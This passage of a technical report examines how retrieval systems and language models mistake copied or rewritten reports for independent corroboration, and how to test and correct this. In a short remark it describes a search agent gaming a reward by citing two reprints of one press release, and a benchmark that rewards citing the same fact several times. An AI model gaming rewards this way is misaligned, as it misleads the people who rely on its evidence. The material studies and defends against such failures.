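| Copy of the first pick | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.370 |
| Rewrite of the first pick | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.380 |
| Independent report of the same fact | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.390 |
| Page about something else on the topic | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.443 |

MMR excludes both the copy and the independent report, the only candidate that could corroborate the first pick. The formula measures similarity of content, and two people who separately report the same fact will write similar things. When Metales and colleagues compared news stories using several models of meaning, the median similarity to the original was 0.84 to 0.94 for independent reports and 0.89 to 0.98 for rewrites. Carbonell and Goldstein advise setting λ close to 1 when a user wants documents that may reinforce each other.

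MMR can also lower ranking quality. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports that it did so consistently in specialised collections. Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Balance*, found that MMR and similar methods did harm when the candidate passages contained few near-duplicates, but helped when near-duplicates crowded the top results and the question needed several pieces of evidence. On HotpotQA, the methods went from harmful to helpful when the share of near-duplicates among all candidate pairs reached somewhere between 0.12% and 0.30%. In a set of 100 passages, that is roughly 6 to 15 pairs, a range that five copies of one page would reach because they make ten pairs.

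Brouillette and colleagues propose switching to varied results only when the top passages contain fewer distinct documents than the question needs. For a question with a single answer, such as when the Tarnbrook footbridge opened, one document is enough, so the system never switches, which is reasonable for finding the date but doesn't help anyone check it.

### What merging can lose

A near-copy can differ from the original in a detail that matters. If an editor reprints a 400-word article and corrects 1926 to 1936, only five of its 396 five-word sequences change, and the overlap with the original is still 0.98. A system that keeps only the earliest report from each group would discard the correction.

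Pages built from a common template cause a similar problem, because they can look like near-duplicates even when their content differs. Lee, Tan and Teo, in *Cutting Redundant Knowledge for Effective RAG*, removed near-duplicates from a million short passages. Two dictionary-style entries for different words, "randomised" and "degenderised", overlapped by 0.79, just below the removal threshold of 0.8. Removing 2% to 4% of the passages barely changed accuracy. That suggests moderate cleaning is fairly safe, but the tests used common-sense questions, which rarely depend on one passage.

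In Metales and colleagues' experiment with real articles, the software wrongly merged independent reports as copies in only 12 of 1,038 independent groups. In their simulation, raising the rate of these mistakes from 5% to 30% reduced the share of true claims that phi4 accepted from 49% to 42%.

Even a perfect record of origins wouldn't show which documents are worth reading. In Ross and colleagues' experiment, adding genres improved accuracy although all the documents shared one origin, so a system that kept one document per origin would have lost that gain. Keeping one record per family also made answers worse in the experiment on agent memory. A system could instead count each group of related documents once but still give the model any passages that differ between them.

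## Does it help to tell or train a model to count sources once?

Telling a model that several reports share one source can stop it from counting them separately, but some models ignore the information and others become too sceptical. An instruction to count each source once can make a good model's answers less accurate. Training has given more consistent results, though so far only in small models with artificial documents.

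Unlike merging, these methods leave every document in the context, so they keep details that differ between copies. Someone still has to find out where the documents came from.

### Notes and tables about a shared source

In the experiment with false claims about invented people, Metales and colleagues also told the judge models where three identical reports had come from. One version of the prompt had a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and that "they are one source". Another had a table that listed each report's outlet beside the same wire-story number, with no instruction. The models accepted these shares of the false claims:

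| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 3 copies and note | 3 copies and table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 42% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 1% |

phi4 showed no significant response to the note or the table. Llama 3.2 ignored the note but responded to the table, although it still accepted far more claims than after one report. Gemini 2.5 Flash also responded more to the table.

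A judge that counted the three copies as one source would accept about as many claims as it does after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted far fewer, and with the note it also rejected all the true claims about invented people. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning instead of counting sources. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have done something similar. With the note, it accepted 79% of the claims after three copies but only 20% after ten, although both cases had only one source.

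Forcing the models to choose between "true" and "false" makes Gemini 2.5 Pro's reaction to the note look more extreme. When it could also answer "unsure", it did so for every claim that came with the note. Without the note, it was unsure about 89% of the claims after a single report, so the note made it only slightly more cautious than it was after one report.

Notes about sources can also be wrong. When Metales and colleagues labelled three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. If such a label were mistaken, the model could reject a true story that three reporters had checked separately. Falsely labelling the copies as independent did less damage, since it didn't significantly raise any model's acceptance. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that a claimed origin can change how much weight evidence gets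 even when nothing in the text authenticates it. A search system should therefore take such notes from its own records, not from claims in the retrieved pages.

### How obeying an instruction can make answers worse

The judge experiment can't show how far a model should lower its confidence, because it has no correct probability for comparison. Shao and colleagues can provide one because their prompts state exactly how the reports depend on each other. They used 2,976 cases, 744 at each of four levels of dependence, with three reports from each of two sources.

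Each model answered every case with and without an added instruction. For each source, it was to "use only its earliest original report and count it once". The researchers then measured the average squared distance between the model's probability and the correct one:

| Model | Answers matching the rule, independent reports | Error without instruction, independent reports | Error with instruction, independent reports | Change in error, pure copies |
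|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 of 744 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 of 744 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 of 744 | 0.014 | 0.043 | −0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 of 744 | 0.079 | 0.065 | −0.003 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly in all 2,976 cases. Without it, their answers were already within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but three cases across both models, so there was almost nothing to improve. When the reports were independent, the instruction made both models discard good evidence.

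Suppose all six reports say yes and the starting probability is 0.5. If the reports are independent and each is 65% reliable, the correct probability is 0.98. Counting one report per source gives 0.78, which is 20 percentage points too low. The 0.78 figure would be correct if each source's three reports were pure copies.

The benefit of an instruction is

benefit = error without the instruction − error with the instruction

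For a model that follows the instruction perfectly, the second term is the rule's own error, which is 0.044 for independent reports and 0 for pure copies. Following the instruction therefore helps only if the model's error was previously larger than the rule's. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreeing reports from one source at every level of dependence, which the instruction is meant to correct. But with independent reports its error was only 0.014, and following the instruction raised it to 0.043. With pure copies, following the instruction cut its error from 0.031 to 0.001. The instruction went from harmful to helpful somewhere between a dependence of 0.3 and 0.6.

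The instruction improved GPT-6 Luna's answers, although the model mostly didn't follow it. Luna tended to stay close to the starting probability and make too little use of the reports. Of its 165 answers that matched the rule, 164 came in cases where the rule's answer was the starting probability. The instruction still moved the answers that didn't match closer to the correct ones on average. With independent reports, ranking the models by how well they obeyed the instruction would have put them in the reverse order of how much they benefited. At the other three levels of dependence, Luna's gains were small enough to be due to chance.

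Shao and colleagues also tried a milder note, telling the models that copies and rewordings add nothing, that different original reports from one source may add something, and that they should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. This note was much safer, raising error by at most 0.0002 across the four models and four levels of dependence. But it also did less for Haiku, the model that needed help, reducing its error on pure copies by 0.003 instead of 0.030.

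The strong models' near-perfect answers depended on information that a search system rarely has. In an exploratory test, Shao and colleagues replaced the exact figures for dependence with one of four verbal levels and withheld some other details. Claude Opus 5.5 then matched the full-information answer in 319 of 998 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435, down from all 998 for both. The researchers didn't test the count-once instruction in this version. It might do less harm, or even help, when strong models have to guess how dependent the reports are.

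### Two papers from one clinical trial

The medical tests in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* show that a model may need to be reminded of a relationship between sources that it can already recognise. In one test, about the migraine drug erenumab, a model starts with the main paper from a trial called STRIVE and then receives either a later STRIVE analysis or a paper from a separate trial, ARISE.

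When asked which of two papers came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 chose correctly in all ten calls on each of three medical topics. In separate calls that asked it to combine the evidence, it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five calls on each topic. It made this mistake only when the later paper had different content, not when it was an exact repeat.

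The researchers tried two remedies on one of the topics, a treatment for kidney disease. They either told the model how the two papers were related or gave it a general rule about papers from the same study. Each remedy reduced GPT-5.5's errors from five in five calls to none, and the model still credited the independent trial every time. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, still made the error in all five calls with each remedy.

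In a later test on two more topics, each paper was labelled with its trial and the models were told to combine the evidence trial by trial. GPT-5.5's errors fell from four in five calls to none on both topics. Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B made the error every time, with or without the instruction. Ministral 3 8B stopped making it on the one topic where its answers could be scored.

These numbers are small, and the five calls repeated the same prompt, so they measure a model's consistency rather than its performance on five different trials. The two remedies were tested on one topic, and the labels on two. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-5.5 can use a relationship once someone points it out, but it can't establish how often other models would fail to do so.

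### Does the model need the facts or a rule?

A note about sources may work because it repeats a fact the model overlooked, because it arranges the facts more clearly, or because it explains how to use them. Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities with three Qwen models and 500 invented scenarios. They added one of four texts to each scenario:

- irrelevant material of similar length
- a plain restatement of the facts about the sources
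- the same facts in a ledger, arranged by source and evidence
- the ledger with a general rule for weighing evidence

The rule had its largest effect on how the models used a source's past accuracy. In the original scenarios, swapping the two sources' track records changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 1 percentage point. Restating the facts raised this to 26 points, the ledger left it at about 25, and the rule raised it to 64.

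The results for independence were different. In the two models with 27 billion parameters, the ledger increased the effect of a separate observation by 9 and 11 points compared with the plain restatement. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the rule raised the effect from 36 to 58 points, although none of the additions made the model use track records. A prompt that works for one kind of information, or on one model, may therefore do little for another.

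The experiment has two limitations. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt cut Qwen3.5-27B's sensitivity to the order of the reports from 42 points to 16, so a longer prompt can change a model's behaviour regardless of what is added. The scenarios had no correct answer, so a larger effect shows only that the model used the information more, not whether it used it better. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also changed their answers when told to count sources once, and the changes made them less accurate.

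### Training a model to ignore a repeated table

Schuster and colleagues first tried to correct repetition bias with a prompt. They told the models to assess the sources behind each answer and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the bias, but in most cases repeating a table from social media still led the models to depart from their original ranking of sources.

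The researchers then trained Gemma 3 4B using two copies of the model. One, the teacher, stayed fixed. The other, the student, learned to give the teacher's answer to a conflict between two tables even when its own prompt showed one of the tables twice. Training minimised

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

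D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when they are identical. Suppose the teacher gives the government's answer a probability of 70%, and the student's probability drops to 35% when the social media table appears twice. The second divergence is then about 0.25, and training reduces it by moving the student's probability back towards 70%. The first term discourages the student from changing its answers when nothing is repeated.

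Schuster and colleagues trained on 1,500 conflicts between newspapers and named individuals, then tested the student on different entities and on sources it hadn't seen in training. They also added a prompt asking it to consider credibility, so these results combine training and prompting:

| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before | After | Preference for the government without repetition, before | After |
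|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against a table with no source | 45.9 points | 9.6 points | 29.6 points | 21.5 points |
| Government against social media | 33.2 points | 7.2 points | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |

The first row gives the study's main result, a 79.2% reduction in repetition bias with 72.5% of the original preference intact. The student's success with new types of source suggests that it learned something general about repeated tables. But the training never included a second document with new evidence for the same answer. A student that learned to ignore every additional document supporting an answer would have done just as well in training, but would be unable to recognise real corroboration.

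### Training on relays and new evidence together

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained models both to ignore a report that only passes on earlier evidence and to respond to one that adds an observation. Each of their invented cases has a yes-or-no question, such as whether a valve is open. The prompt gives each source's past accuracy and the earlier report, if any, that a new report came from, which is enough information to calculate the correct probability.

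The training compares versions of the same case. Let s be the model's log-odds for "yes", the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by that of "no". If A is the original observation and B a new one, the model should satisfy

s(A and relays) = s(A)

s(A, relays and B) − s(A and relays) = the correct change from adding B to A

The first condition stops relayed reports from changing the answer. The second makes a new observation count by the right amount, however many relays came before it. Huang and colleagues penalised departures from either condition, wrong probabilities, and changes in the answer caused by the order of the reports.

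They compared this with ordinary training on correct probabilities, using two small models. After eight relays that added no evidence, Qwen3-4B's log-odds had moved by an average of 1.01 with ordinary training and 0.09 with the new method. A probability that started at 50% would end at 73% with ordinary training and 52% with the new method. For Phi-4-mini, the average movement fell from 1.11 to 0.12. Errors in responding to new evidence fell by 41% and 44% in the two models.

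To check that the models hadn't simply stopped responding to everything, Huang and colleagues compared pairs of reports with the same author and result, one described as a relay and the other as a new measurement. After ordinary training, the difference in the models' responses was only 3–7% of the correct size. The new method raised it to 77–78%.

The comparison probably overstates what the special training conditions contributed. Ordinary training used seven versions of each case, none with a report that only relayed old evidence. The new method used 13 versions, including several with relays, so some of the improvement may come from seeing relays at all. The probabilities also became less accurate when the test used starting probabilities and track records outside the training range.

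The new training also reduced errors in a simulated confirmation loop. In each of three rounds, simulated people passed the model's claim back to it, more often if the model had been more confident. Depending on the measure, errors fell by 65% to 77% for Qwen3-4B and 79% to 91% for Phi-4-mini. However, the models were told exactly which reports were relays, information that ordinary web pages don't provide.

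Neither training method has been tried on an agent that runs its own searches. A developer could reward such an agent for finding independent sources, as long as the reward doesn't just count sources. Zhao and colleagues grade search agents by checking first whether an answer has at least two supporting sources, and later whether those sources are independent. If a reward used only the first check, an agent could pass by citing two reprints of the same press release.

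### When is an instruction worth using?

An instruction to count sources once is most useful when a model overcounts, the documents are mostly copies, and the system can identify which ones share a source. For example, the instruction raised Claude Haiku 5.5's error by about 0.030 on independent reports and lowered it by about the same amount on pure copies. A system handling only these two kinds of case would benefit from the instruction only if at least half were copies.

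If a model already weighs dependence well, it is safer to state what is known about the documents' origins, perhaps with the milder note, and let the model do the weighing. If a model ignores such information, as phi4 and Qwen3-4B did, the software has to group the documents. Liu and colleagues recommend grouping records before the model reads them, so that how the system counts sources doesn't depend on whether the model follows instructions. This doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, because the model's response to grouped records still varies.

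No instruction can supply a missing origin, such as the unnamed source behind the Tarnbrook travel blog.

Shao and colleagues suggest that developers who have questions with known answers run the model with and without the instruction, and adopt it only if the Brier score improves enough to justify the cost. The comparison needs repeating whenever the model or the rest of the prompt changes. In another exploratory test, they told Claude Haiku 5.5 to answer without showing its reasoning, and the number of answers within 0.001 of the correct probability fell from 375 to 75 out of 998.

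## How can one test whether repetition is producing false confidence?

A team can test for false confidence by giving a model the same claim in one report, in several copies of that report, and in several independent reports. The model's confidence should stay level when the team adds copies and rise when it adds independent reports. The model passes only if both happen, because a model that ignored every additional document would also be no more confident after seeing copies.

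Such a test is fairly cheap. Shao and colleagues paid between $0.43 and $80.06 per model for 14,400 prompts.

### Building reports with known origins

The test should use claims about things the model can't know, such as the birthplace of an invented person. Metales and colleagues provide a good template, but their differently worded reports didn't explain how each outlet had learned the fact. If a model trusts such reports more than copies, it may be making a mistake, or it may be reasonably guessing that the reporters worked separately. Bara proved that a reader can't tell from the reports alone whether they did. Unless the text shows where the reports came from, there is no single correct answer to compare the model's answer with.

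Suppose the claim is that Ilse Varden was born in Korsby. One reporter read the parish register, a second interviewed her older brother, and a third found a school enrolment form. The prompt explains that each kind of check is right 65% of the time, that their errors are unrelated, and that the claim is as likely to be true as false before any report. The team then writes five versions:

- no report about Varden
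- one report
- that report and two word-for-word copies
- that report and two rewrites
- all three independent reports

The correct probability is 50% without a report, 65% in the three versions with a single origin, and 86% with three independent reports. The brother's account may sound more convincing than the register, so each of the three reports should serve as the single report equally often.

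The rewrites should still mention the original check, such as the visit to the parish register. A team could add a version that omits the check, as real rewriters often do. This would show how the model responds to unattributed rewrites on the web, but a rise in confidence would no longer prove that the model had reasoned badly.

### Keeping everything else equal

A prompt with three reports is longer than a prompt with one, so the shorter prompt needs unrelated reports as padding. Shao and colleagues avoided this by always showing six reports and varying only one, which was a new report from the same source, a copy of an earlier report, or a rewording of one. The prompt labeled copies and rewordings as such. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol adjusted by exactly the right amount for the new report and treated copies and rewordings almost identically. Claude Haiku 5.5 moved between 1.2 and 2.8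 times as far as it should have.

The team should control for the number of outlets separately, because a model may respond to new names instead of repeated text. It can credit the three copies to one outlet in one version and to three outlets in another. It should also try several numbers of copies, because more copies don't always have a larger effect. In Metales and colleagues' experiment, phi4 accepted fewer false claims after ten copies than after three.

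Order can matter as much as repetition. In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models a correct passage and a false one for multiple-choice questions that each model could answer without documents. The models chose the false answer 38% of the time when the false passage came first and 4% when the correct passage did. A team that always put its copies at the top could mistake the effect of order for that of repetition, so it should rotate the positions of the relevant reports and the padding.

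The model also needs an "unsure" option, and the team should report how often the model uses it, because a fall in wrong answers can badly mislead on its own. Wang and colleagues tested models with passages that were true but described the wrong year, place or person. An instruction to use only applicable passages cut wrong answers based on them from 29% to 15%. But correct answers also fell, from 57% to 7%, because the models now abstained 78% of the time. The instruction required them to abstain, since they weren't allowed to use their own knowledge.

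### An example with 200 claims

Suppose a team runs the five versions on 200 invented claims. For each one, the model answers "true", "false" or "unsure" and states the probability that the claim is true. These are invented results:

| Reports about the claim | "True" | "Unsure" | "False" | Mean stated probability | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 (1%) | 192 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
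| One | 60 (30%) | 136 | 4 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| One and two copies | 88 (44%) | 109 | 3 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| One and two rewrites | 104 (52%) | 94 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Three independent | 132 (66%) | 67 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The first row shows that the model has no useful prior knowledge. After one report, its confidence is about right. Two copies then add 0.08 to its confidence and two rewrites add 0.12, though neither should add any. Two independent reports add 0.18, so the rewrites raise this model's confidence two-thirds as much as real corroboration does.

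The stated probabilities are more informative here than the acceptance rates. There is no correct share of "true" answers, since a cautious model might reasonably answer "unsure" at a probability of 65%. But the share should be the same in the three rows with a single origin.

The test can't detect overcounting in a model already certain after one report, as Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly was in Metales and colleagues' experiment. If confidence is near 100% with both copies and independent reports, the team needs reports that provide weaker evidence.

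### Counting only the answers that changed

Acceptance rose from 60 claims to 88 when the team added copies. Because the model judged the same 200 claims both times, the team can compare its two answers for each claim. Suppose 38 answers changed to "true", 10 changed from "true" to something else, and 152 did neither.

McNemar's test uses only the 48 answers that changed. If copies made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to have moved in either direction, like 48 tosses of a fair coin. With b changes in one direction and a smaller number, c, in the other, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

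p = 2 × Σ (b + c choose k) / 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ, summed from k = 0 to c

If 38 answers changed to "true" and 10 changed away from it, p is about 0.00006, so chance is a very poor explanation. If 80 had changed to "true" and 52 away from it, acceptance would have risen by the same 28 claims, but p would be about 0.02. The evidence is weaker in the second case because a gap of 28 is more likely to arise by chance when more answers change.

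In Metales and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to "true" 22 times and away from it 12 times (p = 0.12). The researchers then raised their p-values to account for their 112 comparisons, since some results will look significant by chance when there are enough comparisons.

A high p-value doesn't show that copies have no effect, because the test may have been too small to find one. A team that wants to show that confidence stays level should decide beforehand how large a rise it would tolerate, say 0.02, and calculate an interval for the actual rise. In the example, suppose the 200 individual changes in stated probability have a standard deviation of 0.20. The 95% interval is then

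0.08 ± 1.96 × 0.20 / √200, or about 0.05 to 0.11

The whole interval lies above 0.02, so the model fails. An interval from −0.01 to 0.01 would be a pass, and one from −0.03 to 0.05 would mean the team needs more claims.

### The same test for a search agent

A search agent writes its own queries and reads the results over several steps, so testing it requires control over the search tool. The team can build a tool that returns prepared pages whatever the agent asks. The first search always returns one report about the claim. After that, the tool follows one of three plans:

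- In the *copy* arm, each search returns the same report at a new address, under a new outlet's name.
- In the *independent* arm, each search returns a report by someone who checked the claim separately.
- In the *control* arm, each search returns a page about something else.

The agent makes five searches and states its confidence in the claim after each. *DualStake* (2026) describes collecting such figures by asking Search-R1 for its confidence after every search. Adding these requests without further training left Search-R1's performance about the same.

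An agent that overcounts copies might give these invented results:

| Searches made | Copy arm: confidence | Copy arm: correct | Independent arm: confidence | Independent arm: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The team should plot these confidence figures twice, first against the number of searches and then against the number of distinct origins. In the first plot, the two arms look alike, as both lines climb and end only 0.06 apart. In the second, the independent arm still rises, but all five points from the copy arm fall on a vertical line at 1. They span 0.20, which is the confidence the agent gained without reading a new origin. If confidence rose by 0.04 in the control arm, searching alone may explain that much of the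 gain, leaving 0.16 for the copies.

A slight fall in confidence in the copy arm would be reasonable. An agent that looks for independent reports four times and finds only copies has learned that there may be none, which is a reason for some doubt if several people would normally have checked the fact.

The team should also run each arm twice with the pages in the same order, to measure how much the agent varies between identical runs. In *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever* (2026), agents received the same six documents in different orders. Even after they had received all six, the searches they proposed next differed more between orders than between repeats of one order, by 5.5 to 14.7 percentage points.

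In a second version, the agent can stop searching at any point. The team records how many searches it makes and whether it answers or abstains. An agent that counts copies as support will tend to stop early in the copy arm, having found only one original source.

A search of recent preprints found no published test of this kind, though a wider search might. The design combines parts of experiments that showed models all their documents at once, so it is unknown how current agents would score. The closest multi-step experiment, Li and colleagues' test of agent memory, didn't measure the agent's confidence.

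### What to log once a system is in use

In ordinary use, nobody controls the search results and the right answer is usually unknown. A team can still record signs that an agent is going round in circles. The Tarnbrook agent's log would have looked like this:

| What to log | Tarnbrook agent |
|---|---|
| Distinct origins that support the answer | 1, for 8 retrieved passages |
| Web queries that nearly repeat an earlier one | 0 of 3 |
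| Searches that found a new origin for the claim | 1 of 4 |
| Confidence before and after each search | Only the final 95% |
| Change in confidence without one origin and all its copies | Not tested |

The second row shows why the repeated-query rate isn't enough, and the third row covers what that rate misses. For the second row, the software should compare each query with every earlier query in the run, not just the previous one.

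The logged number of origins will usually be too high, because the software counts every copy or rewrite it misses as another origin. An answer with one logged origin is therefore suspect, but an answer with three may actually have fewer.

An agent can help by recording where claims originate as it reads. The instructions in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training and testing environment for forecasting agents, require the agent to list established facts with a note about the source of each. One suggested note is "three articles, but all cite the same press release". The agent must write these judgements down because the system doesn't carry its reasoning forward to later steps. But an agent that hasn't noticed a common source won't record it, so these notes can't replace a separate check.

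### Removing an origin and all its copies

The last row of the log needs an extra run, in which the model answers again after the team removes one origin and every document derived from it. If the Tarnbrook team removed only the history society's page, the answer would still be 1926, because the tourist board, the blog and the hotel all repeat it. The team might then wrongly conclude that the answer didn't depend on the society. If the team removed the whole group, only the pages about the ferry would remain, and the agent should answer "unsure".

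In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this mistake would occur, using long documents that state the same fact in several places, such as a chart and a sentence describing it. For questions that each model had answered correctly, they covered either the place that the benchmark marked as the answer's source or every place that stated the fact.

| Model | Still correct with the marked place covered | Still correct with every copy covered |
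|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76% | 20% |

Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed the same after the first change but not after the second. Covering random lines of the same total area changed far fewer answers, so missing text in general doesn't explain the result. Each model had only 25 to 32 such questions. Some answers didn't change because the fact was still visible in a place the researchers hadn't covered.

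In practice, software has to find the copies. Yuan and colleagues had a model write down the fact, search for passages that might state it, and check each one. Covering the passages it found had 78% of the additional effect of covering every copy that the annotators had marked. Covering every block of text that contained the key number or phrase removed at least as many answers, but it covered three times the area and more often changed answers that should have stayed the same.

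Removing every source that shares an origin shows whether an answer depends on that origin, but not which copy the model used. The test is more useful if the team also measures the model's confidence. With three independent reports, removing one should lower the correct probability only from 0.86 to 0.78. If an agent cites several sources and is 95% confident, but becomes unsure without the sources from one origin, all of that confidence came from that origin. The team should compare the result with a run that removes an equal amount of unrelated text.

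### Benchmarks that accept only one copy

Many retrieval benchmarks mark only one passage as correct for each fact, so a retriever gets no credit for returning another passage with the same fact. This matters little for collections with few repeated facts, but companies often search collections with many. Cho and Lee (2026) found in *RARE* that 63% of the facts in a set of financial reports also appeared in another passage. The figure was 50% for patents, 25% for US laws and 1.4% for a sample of Wikipedia.

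Cho and Lee built a benchmark that counts every copy of a needed fact as correct. A language model splits the documents into single facts, an embedding model finds similar facts in other passages, and the language model decides whether they are equivalent. Even with this fairer scoring, overlapping documents were hard to search. For questions that needed four facts, a strong retriever found all of them in its top ten results 66% of the time on Wikipedia, 28% on patents, 8.5% on financial reports and 5% on laws. Cho and Lee suggest that passages repeating one fact crowd out passages containing the others. Scoring that accepts only one passage per fact can therefore understate a retriever's quality, while a test collection with few near-copies can overstate how well it will work in use.

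Yuan and colleagues measured how much credit single-passage scoring withholds. On a benchmark of long documents, 19.5% of the questions they could use had an exact copy of a required fact outside the marked evidence. An AI model made these annotations, and human reviewers who checked some of them found missed copies, which suggests a true figure of about 30%. The next table covers 46 questions with a copy on another page and shows how often each retriever ranked a correct page first:

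| Retriever | Only the marked page counts | Any page with the fact counts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 20% | 43% |
| E5-base | 20% | 39% |
| ColPali | 37% | 54% |
| ColQwen2 | 43% | 57% |

Accepting copies raised the scores of BM25 and E5-base, which search the text, more than those of ColPali and ColQwen2, which search images of the pages. It nearly halved the gap between BM25 and ColQwen2. Over all 208 questions, most of which had no such copy, the scores rose by only 3 to 5 points.

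A benchmark can also reward an AI system for citing copies. Yuan and colleagues examined a second benchmark in which nearly half of the questions had some marked quotes that repeated each other, and a system had to cite all of them for full marks. When the researchers gave the same credit for citing just one of the repeated quotes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th of 91 systems and a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 14B rose from 20th to 4th. A team that optimised for the original score would train its system to cite the same fact several times.

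A benchmark that tests whether a system can find an answer is right to give credit for every copy. To test corroboration, it also needs to label each passage with its origin, so that a system that retrieves two copies gets credit for finding the fact but not for confirming it.

### Test questions that repeat each other

If several test questions concern the same person or use the same document, a model may get them all right or all wrong for one reason. Researchers who treat those questions as separate evidence make the same error they are testing for, and their result looks more certain than it is.

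Wang and colleagues' dataset has 959 questions, but many are related. For example, 400 are about minimum wages in US states, and several may concern the same state. Grouping questions that are about the same state or adapted from the same original gives 489 clusters. Merging clusters that share documents or sources of wrong options leaves 132 groups, one of which contains all 400 wage questions.

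To calculate an interval, the researchers drew 489 clusters at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result, 10,000 times in all. They then did the same with the 132 groups:

| Result | Estimate | Interval from 489 clusters | Interval from 132 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more often a false passage misled than a true but inapplicable one | 46.1 points | 41.9 to 50.0 | 30.0 to 57.1 |
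| Effect of putting the false passage first | 34.2 points | 30.2 to 38.0 | 14.9 to 47.0 |
| Effect of putting the inapplicable passage first | 0.9 points | 0.3 to 1.6 | −0.04 to 3.0 |

The estimates stay the same, but the intervals become 2.5 to 4 times as wide. The two large effects are still clear. The small one may be zero, which the narrower interval had seemed to rule out.

Clemen and Winkler's formula for dependent estimates can be used to estimate roughly how much information is lost if claims in the 200-claim example are correlated. Suppose the claims concern 40 invented people, with five claims each, and the changes in confidence for claims about the same person have a correlation of 0.3. The 200 claims then provide as much information as 200 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 91, independent claims. The interval for the effect of copies widens from 0.05–0.11 to 0.04–0.12, and the model still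 fails.

McNemar's test has the same weakness, because it treats every changed answer as independent. The simplest solution is to invent a different person for every claim. If that isn't possible, the team should resample people instead of claims. Repeated runs of one question should likewise be grouped by question. Li and colleagues tested each of their 190 questions in several memory systems and histories, which gave 1,520 answers per method and model. They averaged the results for each question, then resampled the 190 questions.

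### Comparing a system with and without a remedy

The comparison that Shao and colleagues suggest for the count-once instruction works for any remedy. A team runs the same labelled yes-or-no questions, with the same documents, with and without the remedy and compares the Brier scores:

gain = average of [(p without − outcome)² − (p with − outcome)²]

Suppose a remedy lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.70. If the correct answer is no, the squared error falls from 0.90 to 0.49, an improvement of 0.41. If the correct answer is yes, the squared error rises from 0.0025 to 0.09, a loss of about 0.09. The remedy therefore reduces the average error if "yes" is correct in less than 82.5% of such cases, which is the midpoint between the two probabilities. It will help on copied errors but may do harm on well-supported answers.

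Shao and colleagues point out that this comparison doesn't require the team to know how the documents depend on each other. The comparison is noisy, however, because each question has only one outcome. Suppose a team tests 400 questions, and the gains average 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The 95% interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.035. If the team has decided that the remedy is worth adopting only if it gains at least 0.01, it shouldn't adopt it yet, because the true gain may be smaller. With the same average over 1,600 questions, the interval would be 0.013 to 0.027, and the team could adopt the remedy. Both intervals would be wider if the questions were related.

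The labelled questions should have about the same mix of copied and independent documents as the system retrieves in use, since how much a remedy helps can depend on that mix. The team should also rerun the 200-claim test with the remedy in place, because a remedy can improve the Brier score by lowering confidence in everything. In that case, confidence after three independent reports would also fall.
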